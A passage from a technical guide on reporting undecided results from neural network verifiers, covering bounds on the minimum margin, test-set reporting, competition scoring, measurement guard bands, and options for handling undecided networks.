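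A verifier can now check a fixed margin outside a small ball. Inside the ball, a proven bound shows that the network's factor and the smaller terms of the system's equations change the rescaled rate by less than the slack in the certified function's decrease. The constants in this bound can be computed with exact fractions and outward rounding, and dReal can verify the certified function's decrease. The guarantee therefore includes settling at the resting state. For a model of two connected electrical generators, dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on a graphics processor. For a ten-dimensional system, Liu reports only sampling results. Of a million random states, about half lay in the target region, and all of those met the rescaled condition with a margin of at least 0.01, but proving this for the whole region remains difficult for both tools.

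## How to report an undecided result

A search that ends undecided has proved that the minimum margin m* is within ε of zero. Tools and papers often record this result as "unknown", which they also use for runs that proved much less or nothing.

### Four outcomes behind one word

| Outcome | What the run proves about m* | What may change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gap closed to ε with zero inside it | −ε ≤ m* < ε | A smaller ε or tighter bounds |
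| Time or memory ran out | L ≤ m* ≤ U, often with a wide gap | More time or tighter bounds |
| Numerical failure | Nothing reliable | Different arithmetic or another solver |
| Unsupported network | Nothing | Another verifier |

A result is undecided only if the search stops by itself without a proof or counterexample, not if it runs out of time or memory. If a time limit ends the interval search on the two-tanh network with b = 0.3003 after three rounds, the upper bound U is only 0.00082, but the lower bound L is −0.216, so the network could still violate the requirement by up to 0.216. Without the time limit, the search stops by itself after 11 rounds, and any violation is at most 0.00073. A verifier that runs out of memory may also lose its bounds when the operating system ends the program, unless it saved them during the search.

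A numerical failure may show up as an overflow, a result that is not a number, an error message from a solver, or a lower bound above the upper bound, which means at least one of the two bounds is wrong. Bounds computed before the failure are usable only if the arithmetic behind them was sound.

If a verifier cannot process a network, that is a limitation of the verifier. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, running each verifier only on the networks it could process. Of the five verifiers that run on CPUs, only VeriNet supports tanh. If König had counted unsupported networks, each of the other four would have added 1,200 "unknown" results for tanh networks it had not examined.

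The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers how to select and apply formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. The introduction to its draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC, 2022), lists the possible results as a proof, a counterexample or "an inconclusive result". "Inconclusive" fits all four outcomes in the table, so a report that uses the term should also say why the result was inconclusive.

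### Three misreadings

The verifier bounds m*, which is a fixed number, and does not estimate a probability, so readers who take "undecided" to mean "probably safe" are mistaken. A probability inferred from the bounds can be badly wrong. For b = 0.3003, the network is safe, but about 98% of the interval from L to U is below zero because U is almost exactly m* while L is still far too low. Someone who treated every value in the interval as equally likely would give the network about a 2% chance of being safe.

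Past results do not supply reliable odds either. König tested the tanh networks on 600 cases with handwritten digits and 600 with small colour images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.012. The second row for each set of images combines two verifiers that run on graphics processors (GPUs), α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB:

| Images | Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
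| Digits | VeriNet (CPU) | 527 | 29 | 44 |
| Digits | GPU verifiers | 291 | 28 | 281 |
| Colour | VeriNet (CPU) | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Colour | GPU verifiers | 3 | 494 | 103 |

VeriNet settled none of the colour cases, and at least 494 of them turned out to be violations. On the digits, the GPU verifiers left 281 cases open, and VeriNet's proofs show that at least 236 of those were safe. An open case was usually unsafe in one experiment and usually safe in the other. (These counts do not separate timeouts from undecided verdicts.)

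A second misreading is that a nearly safe network is safe. The verdict limits the size of a violation, but a small violation can have a large effect. A classifier with a margin of −0.0001 picks the wrong class, just as it would at −5. Small violations can also be common. With b = 0.3, the two-tanh margin never falls below −0.00029, but it is negative on almost 2% of the region.

The argument is better when the margin has physical units. If a distance estimate is allowed to be wrong by up to 250 millimetres, an error of 250.5 millimetres may well be harmless. In that case the engineer should change the limit to 251 millimetres and verify the new limit, because it would be false to report that the old one was satisfied.

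The third misreading is that the verifier failed. An undecided run ended as designed and proved two inequalities about m*. Someone who mistakes the result for a timeout will rerun the search with a longer time limit and get the same answer, because the search stopped when it reached ε. Only a smaller ε or better bounds can help. After a real timeout, a smaller ε doesn't help, because the search never reached the original one.

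### What the entry should contain

A report on a single run needs both bounds (L and U), the tolerance ε, the best input found with its margin, the arithmetic used, and the reason the run stopped. L and U usually locate m* more precisely than the verdict and ε alone. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a standard for checking measured quantities against limits, similarly recommends reporting the uncertainty as an interval. Verifiers such as E-Globe already return an interval.

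The best input lets anyone check U with a single evaluation of the network. L is much harder to check, since it depends on every bound the verifier computed, so the reader has to know which arithmetic produced it. For b = 0.3003, the entry could look like this, assuming that the verifier used double precision and rounded its bounds outward:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Network | m(x) = 0.3003 + tanh(2x) − tanh(x) |
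| Property | m(x) ≥ 0 for every x from −1 to 1 |
| Verdict | Undecided |
| Reason for stopping | U − L fell below ε after 11 rounds of halving |
| Tolerance ε | 0.001 (0.17% of the margin's range) |
| Lower bound L | −0.00073 |
| Upper bound U | 0.000017 |
| Best input found | x = −1087/2048, about −0.53076, with margin 0.000017 |
| Part of the region still open | −0.56 to −0.50 |
| Verifier's arithmetic | Double precision, outward rounding |
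| Deployed network | Single precision, η = 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

An undecided result should come with a plain sentence: "The search did not settle whether this network is safe, but any violation is at most 0.00073 and occurs between −0.56 and −0.50."

A report should round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The computed L is about −0.0007296, and shortening it to −0.0007 would state a stronger bound than the verifier proved. The report should also store the input exactly, because in a network with hundreds of inputs, small changes to all of them can together change the margin.

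The writer can report a timeout using the same fields, with a different verdict and reason. After a numerical failure, the writer should leave L and U blank unless they are proven valid.

### Reporting a whole test set

For a test set, the report should give the shares of cases that the verifier proved, refuted and left undecided. The numbers in this table are invented and describe two networks tested on the same 200 images:

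| Network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | True safe share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 150 (75%) | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) | 75% to 90% |
| B | 140 (70%) | 4 (2%) | 56 (28%) | 70% to 98% |

The true safe share lies between the proved share, if every undecided case is unsafe, and the sum of the proved and undecided shares, if every undecided case is safe. If a report gave only the proved share, A would rank above B, although B may be safe on more images.

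Leaving out the undecided cases is worse. For A, it gives 150 out of 170, or 88%. Applying that rate to all the images means assuming that the undecided ones are safe as often as the others, and König's results show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

Timeouts and errors widen the range as much as undecided verdicts do, but the report should count them separately because, unlike undecided verdicts, they don't limit how large a violation can be. If 12 of A's 30 open cases are undecided verdicts and 18 are timeouts, then at least 162 of the 200 images, or 81%, have m* ≥ −ε, a count that includes the undecided cases but none of the timeouts.

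König's counts give real ranges of this kind. On the digits, the safe share of the tanh cases is between 87.8% and 95.2% according to VeriNet's results, and between 48.5% and 95.3% according to those of the GPU verifiers. Both ranges are correct, and they differ only because the tools differ. For the colour images, the range is 0% to 100% with VeriNet and 0.5% to 17.7% with the GPU verifiers.

Settling more of the undecided cases narrows these ranges, but testing more images does not, so they are not confidence intervals. If the images are a random sample from a larger population, there is also sampling error, which the ranges do not include.

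### Tables that change the question

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) uses δ for the radius of the input region. Its results change from "inconclusive" to "true" as δ shrinks because a smaller region is easier to prove safe. This change could be mistaken for a verifier resolving doubtful cases with a finer tolerance.

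Their network uses 60 sonar readings to tell rocks from metal cylinders. They checked four inputs, first with a fast method that overestimates the possible outputs and then with an exact one, which is available because the network is piecewise linear. At a radius of 0.01, the fast method was inconclusive for three of the four. At 0.001 it proved the first and third of these robust, but this says nothing about the larger region. The exact method settled the original question:

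| Input | Fast method, δ = 0.01 | Exact method, δ = 0.01 | Exact method's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Inconclusive | Violated | 4.4 s |
| 2 | Inconclusive | Violated | 206 s |
| 3 | Inconclusive | Robust | 34 s |
| 4 | Robust | Robust | 8 s |

For input 1, the proof at the smaller radius and the violation at the larger one are both correct. A report that lists several radii should therefore treat each radius as a separate property with its own verdict.

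For another benchmark, networks that control a hovering drone, Antal and colleagues used the label "False" whenever a method did not prove a network safe. The fast method returned "False" in all 16 cases. The exact method found 9 of them safe and 3 unsafe, and reached its 48-hour limit on the other 4. Antal and colleagues explain the label, but a reader who skips the explanation would conclude from the fast method's results that all these networks are unsafe.

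### How competitions score "unknown"

The rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* give 0 points for "unknown", a timeout and a runtime error alike, so tools gain nothing by telling them apart. With 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one, a tool whose guess is right with probability p gains points on average when

10p > 150(1 − p), or p > 93.75%.

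The penalty for a wrong "unsat" discourages wild guessing, but it applies only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This protection is weakest when m* is just below zero, because the violating inputs may be so hard to find that no tool returns one. A guessed "unsat" then earns 10 points, while reporting "undecided" earns none.

SV-COMP, the corresponding competition for ordinary software, has a similar penalty but checks answers differently. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give these scores:

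| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program meets the property | +2 | −32 |
| The program violates the property | +1 | −16 |
| No answer | 0 | |

Guessing either answer raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 94.1% of the time (16/17). Each task comes with an expected answer, so the organisers can penalise a wrong proof even if no other tool refutes it. In many categories the verifier must also supply a witness, evidence that a separate program can check, and a correct answer scores no points unless a checker confirms its witness. A lucky guess is therefore worth less than in VNN-COMP, although some categories still do not require witnesses for proofs.

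SV-COMP also ranks tools separately by their proofs and by the violations they find. It introduced the ranking for proofs in 2026. Separate rankings make a tool's strengths easier to see, much as separate shares do for a test set.

Neither competition rewards a verifier for showing that m* lies between −0.00073 and 0.000017. That is reasonable when the goal is to rank verifiers, but someone deciding whether to deploy a network needs those two bounds.

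### Guard bands in measurement

Measurement laboratories have long faced the same problem. A scale or thermometer gives a value with some uncertainty, and the laboratory has to say whether the object meets a limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, compares several rules for doing so. (In this field, "tolerance" means the range of permitted values and has nothing to do with ε.)

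Under simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the measured value directly with the limit. If the value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. Guarded acceptance moves the acceptance limit inside the permitted range by an amount called a guard band. The guard band is often twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad item at or below 2.3%, assuming normally distributed errors.

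The strengthened specification m(x) ≥ τ is a guarded acceptance rule with guard band τ. The main difference is that ε and η are proven limits on the error. When τ ≥ ε + η, a sound verifier therefore cannot accept an unsafe network, which eliminates the 2.3% risk.

Guarded rejection puts the acceptance limit outside the permitted range. OIML's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded the 100 km/h limit, the police should wait for a reading of about 107 km/h. Requiring a counterexample with m(x) < −η follows the same logic. It suits decisions such as recalling a network already in use, where a wrong rejection would have serious consequences.

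OIML points out that, for a given measurement uncertainty, a guard band lowers either the consumer's risk or the producer's by raising the other. Moving the limit inward protects the consumer from bad items but makes the producer discard more good ones. A verifier can reduce both risks by using a smaller ε, which takes more computing time.

ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for accredited laboratories, also describe a rule with four results. For an upper limit they are:

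- **Pass:** the value is below the limit by more than the guard band.
- **Conditional pass:** the value is below the limit but inside the guard band.
- **Conditional fail:** the value is above the limit by no more than the guard band.
- **Fail:** the value is above the limit by more than the guard band.

Calling an undecided network a "conditional pass" would sound like approval and add no information. The verifier found no input that broke the requirement, but that is true of every undecided network.

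ILAC's procedural advice carries over better. The laboratory and customer should agree on the decision rule before the measurements, and the report should state it, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. Similarly, developers should fix ε, τ and the treatment of undecided verdicts before running the verifier, so that they can't choose whichever rule passes their network.

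### What to do with an undecided network

ISO's standard says that it gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. There are four main options, and they can be combined.

Counting the network as a failure is the simplest option. It needs no further computation, never accepts an unsafe network and leaves no room for dispute. It is the right default for a safety-critical release. However, it also rejects some safe networks, such as the one with b = 0.3003, and with a loose method it can reject many. In the drone benchmark, the fast method failed to prove 16 cases, of which at least 9 were safe.

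Another objection is that blanket rejection hides how close a design came. The network with b = 0.3003 can break the requirement by at most 0.00073. For the network with b = 0.29, the verifier has found an input with a margin of −0.0095. For a third network, L may be −0.2 after a timeout. If all three are reported only as "rejected", the developers can't tell which needs a longer search, which needs a small change and which is definitely broken. This is a reason to keep the bounds in the report, but it doesn't require accepting any of the networks.

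Another option is to refine the search and run it again. ISO recommends something similar for measurements. If the first uncertainty interval contains the limit, the laboratory measures once more and combines the results. This helps good items near the limit to pass, but it also slightly raises the chance of passing a bad one. Rerunning a sound verifier does not have this drawback, because every proof it returns is correct. Its proofs also meet the aim in ISO (2003), the previous edition, that later, more precise measurements should not overturn a declaration of conformity.

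That advantage depends on the verifier being sound. Developers who try one verifier after another until one reports a proof are more likely to get a false proof caused by a bug. Rerunning the same trusted tool with a smaller ε is safer than searching for a tool that gives a more favourable result. If two tools disagree, the developers should find out why before accepting either answer.

Refinement works for b = 0.3003, where a longer search ends in a proof. But it can require a great deal of computation, and if m* is exactly zero it may never settle the question. The developers should therefore set a limit on time or on ε in advance, and reject the network if it is still undecided when the search reaches that limit.

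The developers can also redesign the network to have a larger margin. Raising b from 0.3003 to 0.3013 increases every margin by 0.001, and the same search then returns a proof with ε = 0.001. The larger margin also leaves more room for rounding error. The undecided run's best input and the part of the region still open show where the margin needs to grow. But changing or retraining a network can make it worse at its task, and the original may have been safe already. The new network also needs its own verification, since the old bounds no longer apply.

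Finally, an expert can review the case, which makes most sense when the margin is in physical units and the consequences are well understood. An engineer who knows that an error of 251 millimetres is harmless can reasonably approve an estimator whose error provably never exceeds that, even if the written limit was 250.

But a reviewer cannot determine the sign of m* by judgement. Approving an undecided network means accepting a violation of up to |L|, plus η for rounding, and the reviewer should state this in the approval. With class scores, the reviewer usually has no basis for deciding that such a violation is harmless. Reviewers may also be under pressure to approve a product that is nearly finished.

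Review is even weaker for the other kinds of "unknown". After a timeout with L = −0.2, the reviewer would have to accept a possible violation of up to 0.2. If the verifier fails numerically or doesn't support the network, there is no bound to review, and any approval must rely on evidence other than verification.
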